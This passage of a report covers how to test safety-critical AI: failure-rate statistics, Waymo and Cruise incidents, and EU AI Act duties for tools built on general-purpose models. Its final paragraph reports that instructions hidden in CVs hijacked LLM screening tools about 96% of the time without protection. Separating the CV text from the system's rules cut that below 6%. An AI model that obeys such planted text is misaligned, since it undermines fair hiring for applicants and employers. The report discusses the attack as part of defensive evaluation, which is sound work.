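In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Engineers have largely accepted the point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate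 ultra-high reliability this way.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did the same for automated cars at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their benchmark was the record of human drivers in the United States in 2013, which included 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. These are the miles a fleet would need for 95 per cent confidence:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
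|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles in the first row comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

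### What driverless fleets have measured since

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the first of those distances. The company, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
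| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three failures, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 7.75/n, or 0.03 per million miles, which is a seventh of the human rate. The distances driven are therefore now long enough for a meaningful comparison of serious crash rates.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it relies on crash reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator, and other researchers can reproduce it. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, though not for the time of day. The figures exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

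Waymo states that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, which it does not report separately. At 25 miles an hour, its total mileage equals about 11 million hours of driving. Showing that it meets a target of one death in 10 million hours would require roughly three times as many hours, even if nobody had died.

Some of the published figures also rest on small samples. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100 per cent reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the local human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone does not show that the cars are safer there.

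Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics. The resulting average covers many versions, most of them no longer in use, and the current version may be better or worse than that average. Waymo also collected these miles while carrying passengers, so a provider deciding whether to release its first car has no comparable data.

### Starting from prior evidence

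A provider usually knows something about its system before testing, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge as a prior. But when failures are few, as with the lift doors, the prior affects the result more than the test data do, so an assessor who chooses its shape for convenience may make the result too optimistic without noticing.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor only for beliefs that he or she can defend. It then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem of this kind. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most some less demanding limit *p* is at least:

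θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst case puts all of the assessor's doubt on a failure rate just above *p*. Such a system is unacceptable, but only barely, so it is more likely than any other unacceptable system to survive the test. Setting the expression to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives, for small rates:

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

For lost calls, *p* is one in a million. Suppose the engineering goal is one in 100 million.

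| Confidence in the goal before testing | Calls needed without a loss | Years of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 13 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 7.4 |
| 90% | 755,000 | 1.9 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

For cars, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. They found that 90 per cent confidence before testing that a car meets this goal reduces the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10 per cent confidence raises it to 476 million.

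The last row of the table shows that an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no test, so it matters where that confidence comes from. One possible source is the development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier products, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 per cent, a provider would need eight earlier products that had each been shown to meet the goal of one lost call in 100 million, and hardly any provider will have them.

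Zhao and colleagues have a better answer, which is to rely on a backup simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. The call tool could have a relay that connects the caller directly to the dispatcher whenever the software stops. That would justify some confidence that calls would not be lost. No similar backup exists for missed cardiac arrests, because no simple device can recognise one.

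After a death, the conservative method requires more testing than the 4.7/n bound. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the bound requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion even with 90 per cent prior confidence.

It also calculates how many miles of testing an update needs. If the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version did.

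In practice, companies start with a few cars and add more as they record more failure-free miles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who regard this "confidence bootstrapping" as inevitable and use the conservative method to limit the risk at each stage. Passengers and other road users still bear that risk while companies gather the evidence.

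### Simulating the rare conditions

Simulation can save time by running faster than real life, but a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second can be sped up only a little. Testers can save more time by simulating mainly the dangerous situations. In importance sampling, they make rare conditions common in the simulation, then reduce each result's weight in proportion to how much rarer the condition is in reality.

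Suppose the call tool can lose a call only when the phone network switches to a backup exchange, which happens in one call in 10,000. Losing one call in a million then means losing one in every 100 switched calls. By the rule of three, 300 simulated switches without a loss support the same claim as 3 million ordinary calls without a loss.

This saving depends on the provider's assumptions being correct. If switches are ten times as common as the provider thinks, the bound is ten times too low. If the software can also crash when two alerts arrive at once, no number of simulated switches will reveal it. The simulator must also reproduce the switch accurately, and Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models. Validating a model of rare events takes real examples of them, which the provider lacks.

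Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, have a similar limit. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes that human drivers cause, but not about crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

Providers can at least compare a simulator with reality on events that are common enough to observe, such as hard braking. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to reason formally about how well simulated results match real ones, which it describes as a first step. It also finds that neither testing selected scenarios nor driving ordinary miles is always more effective. Providers have good reason to do both, since ordinary use can expose causes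 of failure that nobody thought to simulate.

### Adding independent channels

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed even further. If two channels each fail in one call in 1,000, and they fail independently, they fail together in one call in a million. The provider could then test each channel on about 3,000 calls and multiply the results.

Separate versions of a program rarely fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The call tool and the dispatchers miss many of the same arrests for this reason, and two AI models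 trained on the same recordings would probably share even more of their mistakes.

Testing cannot easily establish independence either, because joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a joint failure would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, a century of testing would most likely still show no joint failures.

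Redundancy makes systems more reliable, as Littlewood and Strigini accept, but by less than multiplying the separate failure rates suggests. For some designs, the provider can avoid assuming that failures are independent. The relay only has to work when the software crashes, and testers can crash the software on purpose as often as they like. If 3,000 ordinary calls pass without a crash, and the relay then saves the call in all of 3,000 deliberate crashes, the provider can multiply the two one-in-a-thousand bounds to get one in a million, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. The deliberate crashes must resemble real ones, though, and testers would miss any cause they hadn't thought of, such as a power surge that stops the software and burns out the relay at the same moment.

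## How can failures that nobody has listed be found or limited?

Testers can provoke only the failures they think of. Article 9 has the same limit. It requires a provider to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", and the provider then writes a test plan for those risks, so a failure mode that nobody imagined is missing from both the list of risks and the test plan.

Suppose some smartwatches automatically call the emergency number and play a recorded message when the wearer collapses. The call tool processes the recording as the caller's speech and raises no alert because the voice is calm, even though a bystander is shouting in the background that the wearer is not breathing. The prompt for unclear calls does not appear either, because the recording is easy to transcribe. Nobody on the provider's team owned such a watch, so neither the hazard table nor the test set includes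 this kind of call.

### The gap in Article 9

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that Article 9 arguably does too little about harms from emergent behaviour and from interactions that the provider did not anticipate. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when a system's parts interact with each other or the system interacts with its surroundings. The 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues drew from the Act do not explicitly include emergent behaviour or distribution shift, although other lists of AI risks usually cover both.

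*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which discusses the draft law, notes that a provider may leave out the risks of unforeseeable misuse, so that it is responsible only for what it can control and has legal certainty. This justification for the limit is reasonable for misuse, which other people control, but less persuasive for the smartwatch call, in which everybody uses the tool as the provider intended.

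Other duties in the Act arguably do not depend on a list. Article 15(4) requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in itself or in its environment, whether or not anybody foresaw them. This would cover a speech recognition crash, but it may not cover the smartwatch call, where the recording is clear, the transcript is correct and nothing has broken. Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that Article 15 describes robustness only in abstract terms and leaves the detail to standards, which are still missing.

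Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge the overall residual risk, and "overall" could include an allowance for whatever the analysis missed. However, Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider may argue that it cannot reduce a risk it does not know about, but it often can. For example, a rule that dispatchers always ask whether the patient is breathing would help in the smartwatch call, even if its author had never heard of such watches.

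The duty to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring is aimed at failures nobody foresaw, but it takes effect only once the system is in use, when somebody may already have been hurt.

The word "reasonably" presumably refers to what a careful provider would have foreseen, rather than what this provider did foresee. If a week of searching would have revealed the smartwatch call, an authority could treat the risk as foreseeable and the provider as careless. It is still unclear how much searching the Act requires.

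### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car makers have had a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, since 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits in the system's performance, and they can create risk even when nothing is faulty. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, but its way of sorting scenarios works for other systems too.

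The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the call tool, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | **Area 1.** A native speaker describes an arrest in common words, and the tool raises an alert. | **Area 2.** A second-language caller describes one in unusual words, and the tool raises none. |
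| Unknown | **Area 4.** Calls of a kind that nobody tested, which the tool handles correctly. | **Area 3.** The smartwatch call, until somebody discovers it. |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the developer has to evaluate the risk in area 2 and change the design until hazardous behaviour there is improbable enough. For area 3, the developer needs a testing strategy that shows with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

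Testing shrinks area 3 by turning unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains in a safety case for an emergency braking system. The developer can then fix the problem behind each known scenario, which moves it to area 1. At the end of validation, the developer estimates how likely users are to encounter the hazardous scenarios that are still unknown.

That estimate is difficult to make. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a team could remove a thousand scenarios that would cause only minor harm from area 3 and leave one deadly scenario in it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, adds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

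### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in a way its developers had not planned for. The most detailed account is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator. It includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

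The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were driving through an intersection side by side. The Nissan struck a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

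Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Instead, several weaknesses combined:

- Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could see little of the woman except a raised leg. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
- After a frontal impact of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, it pulled over to the outermost lane.
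- The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so it did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
- A side camera showed her legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

The car stopped only because the woman's body resisted its movement. This made one wheel turn differently from the others, and a wheel-speed monitor triggered a stop. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis based on the commissioned report.

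The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the same account of how the car moved. The department suspended Cruise's permit partly because the cars might be unable to respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting.

Whether anyone could have foreseen this accident depends on how it is described. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the car should have kept track of the woman through such a collision. A risk assessment that had to predict the Nissan, the throw and the raised leg would never be finished. But a hazard table can include "the car moves off while somebody is underneath it", which covers this accident and many others. A team using STPA, the method that examines each control action, would have a good chance of finding this hazard by asking when pulling over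 could be unsafe. Koopman similarly warns developers not to let their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

Mileage alone would probably not have exposed the problem. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent.

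### Automated search

Methods for finding such failures earlier differ in who or what proposes the test cases. In automated search, a program proposes them. The developer specifies what may vary, such as the speed of another car or the moment a pedestrian steps out, and a rule for recognising a failure. The program simulates many combinations, keeps those that came closest to failing, varies them and repeats the process. Searching near these cases is necessary because trying every combination is impractical. Ten parameters with ten settings each give 10 billion combinations, which would take 116 days at 1,000 simulations a second. An eleventh parameter with ten settings would increase that to more than three years.

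The methods in ISO 21448 include systematic or random variation of scenario parameters. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a related standard for automated driving, has an annex on using constrained random tests to identify unknown critical scenarios.

To test the call tool, the program could take recordings of calls about confirmed cardiac arrests and add noise, drop fragments of sound or change the voice. The correct answer is still cardiac arrest after each change, so if the alert disappears, the program has found a failure without a person having to judge the call.

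After the accident, Cruise reviewed past driving data and ran extensive simulations of comparable situations. Within about three weeks, it could describe when the failure would occur (after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path) and estimate how often. The tools could evidently explore such scenarios once somebody had pointed to them. But a search that never places a pedestrian on the ground will not find this failure, however long it runs. Similarly, a search on the call tool will find the smartwatch problem only if someone lets the program mix in a second voice.

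### Red teams

Red teams are not limited to the parameters, because their members may attack the system in any way they can think of. A nurse, a telephone engineer and a recent immigrant would try very different things on the call tool, and one of them might own the watch. Red teams are also well suited to raising the insane hypothetical, since their members have no design to defend.

A red team produces a list of failures but not a failure rate. If it finds nothing, that may be because the system is good or because the team is poor. A provider can learn a little more by using two teams that do not talk to each other. Suppose one team finds 12 failures and the other finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The second team has found a third of the first team's failures. If it has also found a third of all failures, there are 30 in total, of which the two teams have found 18 and missed 12.

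Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, and software engineers have borrowed the method, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recount in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. For red teams the estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will find the easy failures, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total small. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a count of defects is also the wrong quantity for a release decision, because ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

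### Near misses

Near misses are cases in which something went wrong but luck, a person or another safeguard prevented harm. They are far more common than accidents and come from real use, so they can include situations that no developer would have thought of. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe how a recorder in the car can capture them by saving data whenever the car makes an emergency manoeuvre or the driver unexpectedly takes over.

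In December 2022, for example, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began to investigate why Cruise's cars sometimes braked hard for no apparent reason, after three reports of rear-end crashes. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the investigation covered 7,632 hard-braking events and linked the software to ten crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users such as cyclists. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes two mechanisms, one in which the car's sensors became less precise when somebody followed very closely and another in which the car reacted wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. It would have been hard to distinguish these mechanisms using only the first three crashes.

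The call tool also has near misses, which are the 280 arrests each year that it fails to detect but dispatchers catch. The provider could sort these by cause. If the "other" category kept growing, that would be good evidence that the hazard table is missing a failure mode. Before release, the provider can collect such cases in a silent trial.

Near misses cannot show how a system behaves after an accident. Before closing a separate investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, NHTSA analysed reports of 1,113 conflicts, five of which ended in a collision, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). The other 1,108 could help engineers understand how the cars avoided people, but could not show what a car would do with a person underneath it, because the collision software had no collision to respond to.

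### Estimating what the search has missed

A provider that has searched for a while will want to know how much is left. A formula by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing, gives an estimate. If *n* is the number of tests and *s* is the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once, then:

Chance that the next case shows a new kind of failure ≈ s / n

This is because any of the *n* calls in the test could have come last. The last call would have been a surprise only if it showed a kind of failure that no other call showed, and this is true of exactly *s* of the *n* calls. If the next call resembles the others, its chance of being a surprise is therefore about *s*/*n*.

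Suppose the provider of the call tool tests 10,000 calls drawn at random from normal traffic. Some kinds of failure occur repeatedly, and five occur only once. The estimated share of calls involving a kind of failure not seen in the test is then 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent. At 400,000 calls a year, that is about 200 calls. Fixing the five kinds that occurred once does not lower this figure, because the 200 calls involve other kinds.

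Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose the formula for release decisions and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3 per cent and the true figure was 27.7 per cent, yet the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 per cent of runs. With 100 reports, this rose to 89 per cent. A provider should therefore add a margin. If it allows for the possibility that the count of five is too low by chance, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is about 10.5, or 420 calls a year. The formula gives zero when no kind appears exactly once, which is too optimistic because even if all 10,000 calls had gone well, the rule of three would allow up to 120 failures a year.

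Like the rule of three, the formula assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how it is used in automated testing to estimate the chance that the next generated input will expose something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this chance depends on how the program generates its inputs and does not measure how often users will encounter the failure. A red team's discoveries likewise depend on how the team searches and do not show how often users will encounter the failures it finds.

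The estimate also depends on how the provider sorts failures into kinds. If it files all five single failures under "background noise", they become one kind that appeared five times. The number of kinds seen once drops to zero, and so does the estimate, even though the tool hasn't changed. The provider should fix its categories before the test, for the same reason that it fixes its thresholds.

Even a perfect estimate would concern only frequency. The formula has no term for harm, so it counts a misspelt street name and a silent failure during a cardiac arrest as one kind of failure each. The failures already found are a poor guide to the severity of the rest, because all five might be trivial and the sixth might kill somebody. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that a defect hidden behind another event cannot affect more users than that event does. The Cruise failure could occur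 only after a collision, so it was certain to be rare, but it still caused the worst accident in the company's history. Severity has to be limited through the system's design and the way the provider releases it.

### Limiting failures that nobody has found

Containment means restricting what a failure can do without knowing what the failure will be. One way is to narrow the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users and settings for which a system is designed and tested. The call tool could process only calls from people's own phones and pass calls from devices straight to the dispatcher. This would exclude the smartwatch call even if the provider had made the rule for another reason. The software has to enforce the limit, because written instructions can't prevent devices from calling.

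Narrow conditions have drawbacks. Switching the tool off for second-language callers would prevent its unknown failures in that group, but it would also deny the group any benefit, which again raises the question of discrimination. And a developer can exclude only the conditions it has thought to describe. The Cruise accident happened on a city street with a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit, well within the conditions for which the company had approved its cars. The low speed presumably kept the injuries from being worse.

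Another way is to add a detector that hands a case to a person when the input looks unlike the training data. Some detectors measure how far the input lies from that data. Others check whether several separately trained models disagree, or whether the model's confidence is low. All of them need a threshold, which involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in the call tool.

Suppose a detector flags 70 per cent of the 200 calls a year with unlisted failures and 2 per cent of all other calls. It would catch 140 of the 200 and miss 60. It would also interrupt dispatchers unnecessarily about 8,000 times a year, roughly doubling the false alerts they already get from the tool, and only one interruption in 58 would be useful. The 70 per cent is also uncertain, because the provider can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar call that somebody thought to collect. A detector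 tested on foreign languages and heavy noise may catch nearly all of those calls and still miss the smartwatch, whose recorded voice is clearer than most callers.

It can be easier to detect that a system's actions are not having the expected effect. The wheel-speed monitor in the Cruise car worked without a model of pedestrians because it only compared the wheels' speeds with one another. But it triggered a stop only after the car had been moving for about four seconds, and the car took another three to come to rest.

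Once a detector or monitor has triggered, the system needs a fallback state it can enter without causing further harm. Engineers of automated cars call this a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In San Francisco, the car's attempt to reach one made the injuries worse. The car had to classify the collision correctly to choose the right fallback, and a fallback that depends on identifying the situation correctly is least reliable when the situation is new.

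Koopman argues that the car should have stayed where it was until a person had assessed the scene. Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting can also cause problems, since stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and emergency crews in the city, and Koopman suspects that criticism of this influenced the design. After a collision, however, blocking traffic for a few seconds matters much less than the risk of driving over somebody.

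The call tool has a simpler fallback, because dispatchers can handle any call without it. This works only as long as they keep the skill. The colonoscopy study suggests that they may lose it, because doctors in that study found fewer growths without AI after getting used to it. The service could switch the tool off for one shift a month to keep dispatchers in practice.

Finally, the provider can begin with a limited release. If the tool first runs in one control room that takes 20,000 calls a year, and unlisted failures occur in 0.05 per cent of calls, they will affect about 10 calls in the first year instead of 200. The provider can study those calls, recalculate the estimate and decide whether to expand. A failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 calls has an 86 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that year.

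A failure that occurs once in a million calls has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the first year, so a first year without such a failure is weak evidence that the system is free of it. A limited release still restricts how many people these rare failures can reach. This matters because a software flaw can affect every copy at once. Cruise's recall, for example, covered all 950 of its driverless systems.

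A new software release can also introduce failures. In an earlier recall report, Cruise described a car that ran into the back of an articulated bus because it had predicted the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see. An update on 12 January 2023 had introduced the error, and Cruise had fixed all affected cars by 25 March. Installing each update on a few cars first would have exposed fewer people to the error.

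During a first release, the provider can also keep a person close enough to intervene. Koopman thinks Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the car from dragging the person it had hit. The driver would only have needed to notice that the car had just hit somebody, without having foreseen the accident.

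## What changes when the system is built on a general-purpose model?

The provider of the call tool chose its own training recordings, so it could count the second-language callers among them and keep the test calls separate. A provider that buys its model can't do either. Many providers now buy a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently and which other companies can build into their own systems. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples.

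A hypothetical company sells a recruitment tool. An employer enters the requirements for a job, and the tool reads each CV, scores it from 0 to 100 and lists reasons for the score. The company wrote the prompt (the standing instructions to the language model), the scoring rules and the user interface. The model belongs to another developer and runs on a cloud company's servers.

### Who counts as the provider?

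A language model becomes part of a high-risk system only when a company builds it into a tool with a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. That company is the provider, and it must meet Articles 9 to 15 for the whole tool, including the behaviour of a model it did not train.

Other people can become providers later. The amended law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, lists three ways: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In recruitment, this could work as follows:

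| Situation | Provider |
|---|---|
| The company sells its tool under its own name | The company |
| A staffing agency resells the tool under the agency's brand | The agency, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| An employer substantially modifies the tool | The employer |
| An employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose maker has clearly excluded such uses | Probably the employer |
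| An employer does the same with a chatbot whose maker advertises it for sorting CVs | The chatbot's maker |

The last two rows differ only in how the chatbot's maker describes its product. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not prevent this classification if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

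When somebody else becomes the provider, the original provider has to cooperate. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that this duty includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such an exclusion takes on all the duties of a provider, with no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them. That may deter a large firm with a legal department, but it is less likely to deter a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot and has never heard of Article 25. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

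### What the model's developer must disclose

The recruitment company has bought a model rather than taken over another company's system, so it relies on two other provisions. The first, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, already applies. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with the Act themselves.

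*Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't explicitly include test results, error rates for different groups of people or known failure modes. The developer has to document its evaluation results, but for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which can request them. National authorities do so through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The authority that supervises the recruitment tool could therefore learn more about the model than the company that has to validate the tool.

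The second provision, Article 25(4), can fill some of these gaps. It requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies it covers. How much the provision helps depends largely on the negotiation, and a start-up with twelve employees has little leverage over one of the world's largest technology companies. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but their use is voluntary.

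The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the company can complain to the Commission if a developer breaks its duties under Article 53. The complaint cannot be anonymous, which may discourage a company whose only product depends on the developer. The channel also covers only the rules for general-purpose models, so the company cannot use it for a dispute over the contract under Article 25(4).

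Developers that publish a model's weights (its learned parameters) under a free and open-source licence need not supply the Article 53 documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) still covers them, but it is unclear how a company would get the required written agreement from a developer whose model it downloaded.

### What the provider cannot see

The model's developer must describe the training data but need not share it, which makes it hard for the company to keep test cases separate from training data. If the company tests its tool on CVs from a public collection, the model may have been trained on them, and the company cannot check. It can avoid the problem by writing new CVs or by using recent ones from employers, with the safeguards that data protection law requires.

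The company may not know all its suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes arrangements in which a provider has a contract only with a cloud company or with the maker of an intermediate system. That supplier gets the model from its developer, who may not know that anyone uses it for recruitment. The paper recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, and limiting the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

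The narrower reading is practical, because nobody can sign an agreement with a company they can't identify. But it would leave the developer in this example with no duty to the recruitment company under Article 25(4), and Schnurr concedes that the article largely doesn't cover what suppliers further up the chain owe each other. The think tank that published the paper received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others, and suppliers of that kind would benefit from this reading.

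Updates are the most serious blind spot. If the developer replaces the model behind the same product name, the tool changes overnight without the recruitment company touching it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives an idea of how much can change. The study asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans.

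OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-named applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant difference. Across all 14 models, results ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point advantage for White names to a 3.01-point advantage for Black names. Gao and colleagues consider an advantage in either direction unfair.

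These were separate products with different names, so the study does not measure the effect of an unannounced update. It does show that a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. The company can protect itself by using a fixed, dated version of the model where the developer offers one, contractually requiring the developer to give notice of model changes, and repeating a standard set of tests on a schedule.

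This test is easy to repeat because a program can generate pairs of applications, whereas a test involving cardiac arrests depends on real cases. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two applications got different answers in 5.8 per cent of pairs. At that rate, about 1,000 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The company would need about 12,000 pairs to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.61 points.

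### Validating the whole tool

A good model can still make a bad recruitment tool. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) treat readiness for use as a property of the whole set-up, including the prompt, screening rules, answer format and user permissions. They tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Each CV contained a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications, and fifteen experts had checked that the patterns made sense.

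The recruitment company can use this design even though it has no register of which applicants would have been good employees. It can remove a required qualification from a CV and check that the score falls, or change the name and check that the score stays the same. These tests show whether the tool applies the employer's requirements, but not whether those requirements predict good work.

Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking models for a judgement. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. When the models compared two CVs, the order of the CVs significantly affected the choice, but Roy and colleagues found little or no bias linked to names. The company therefore has some reason to score each CV separately, as its tool does. The results also mean that a test of the model in one format would not cover a tool that uses another.

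The models' stated reasons also often failed to match their decisions. This matters for human oversight because a recruiter who reads a plausible explanation has little reason to recheck the CV. The company should test whether the listed reasons are true of the CV and consistent with the score.

### Why test results transfer poorly

Even a test of the complete tool may predict its behaviour in use poorly, partly because the input is open-ended. An automated search needs a list of things to vary, and no such list can be complete for free text. Applicants can write anything in a CV, including instructions to the model, perhaps in white letters that a human reader won't see. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, instructions hidden in CVs succeeded about 96 per cent of the time when the system had no special protection. Clearly separating the CV text from the system's own rules, and stating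 who may change those rules, reduced the success rate to below 6 per cent.

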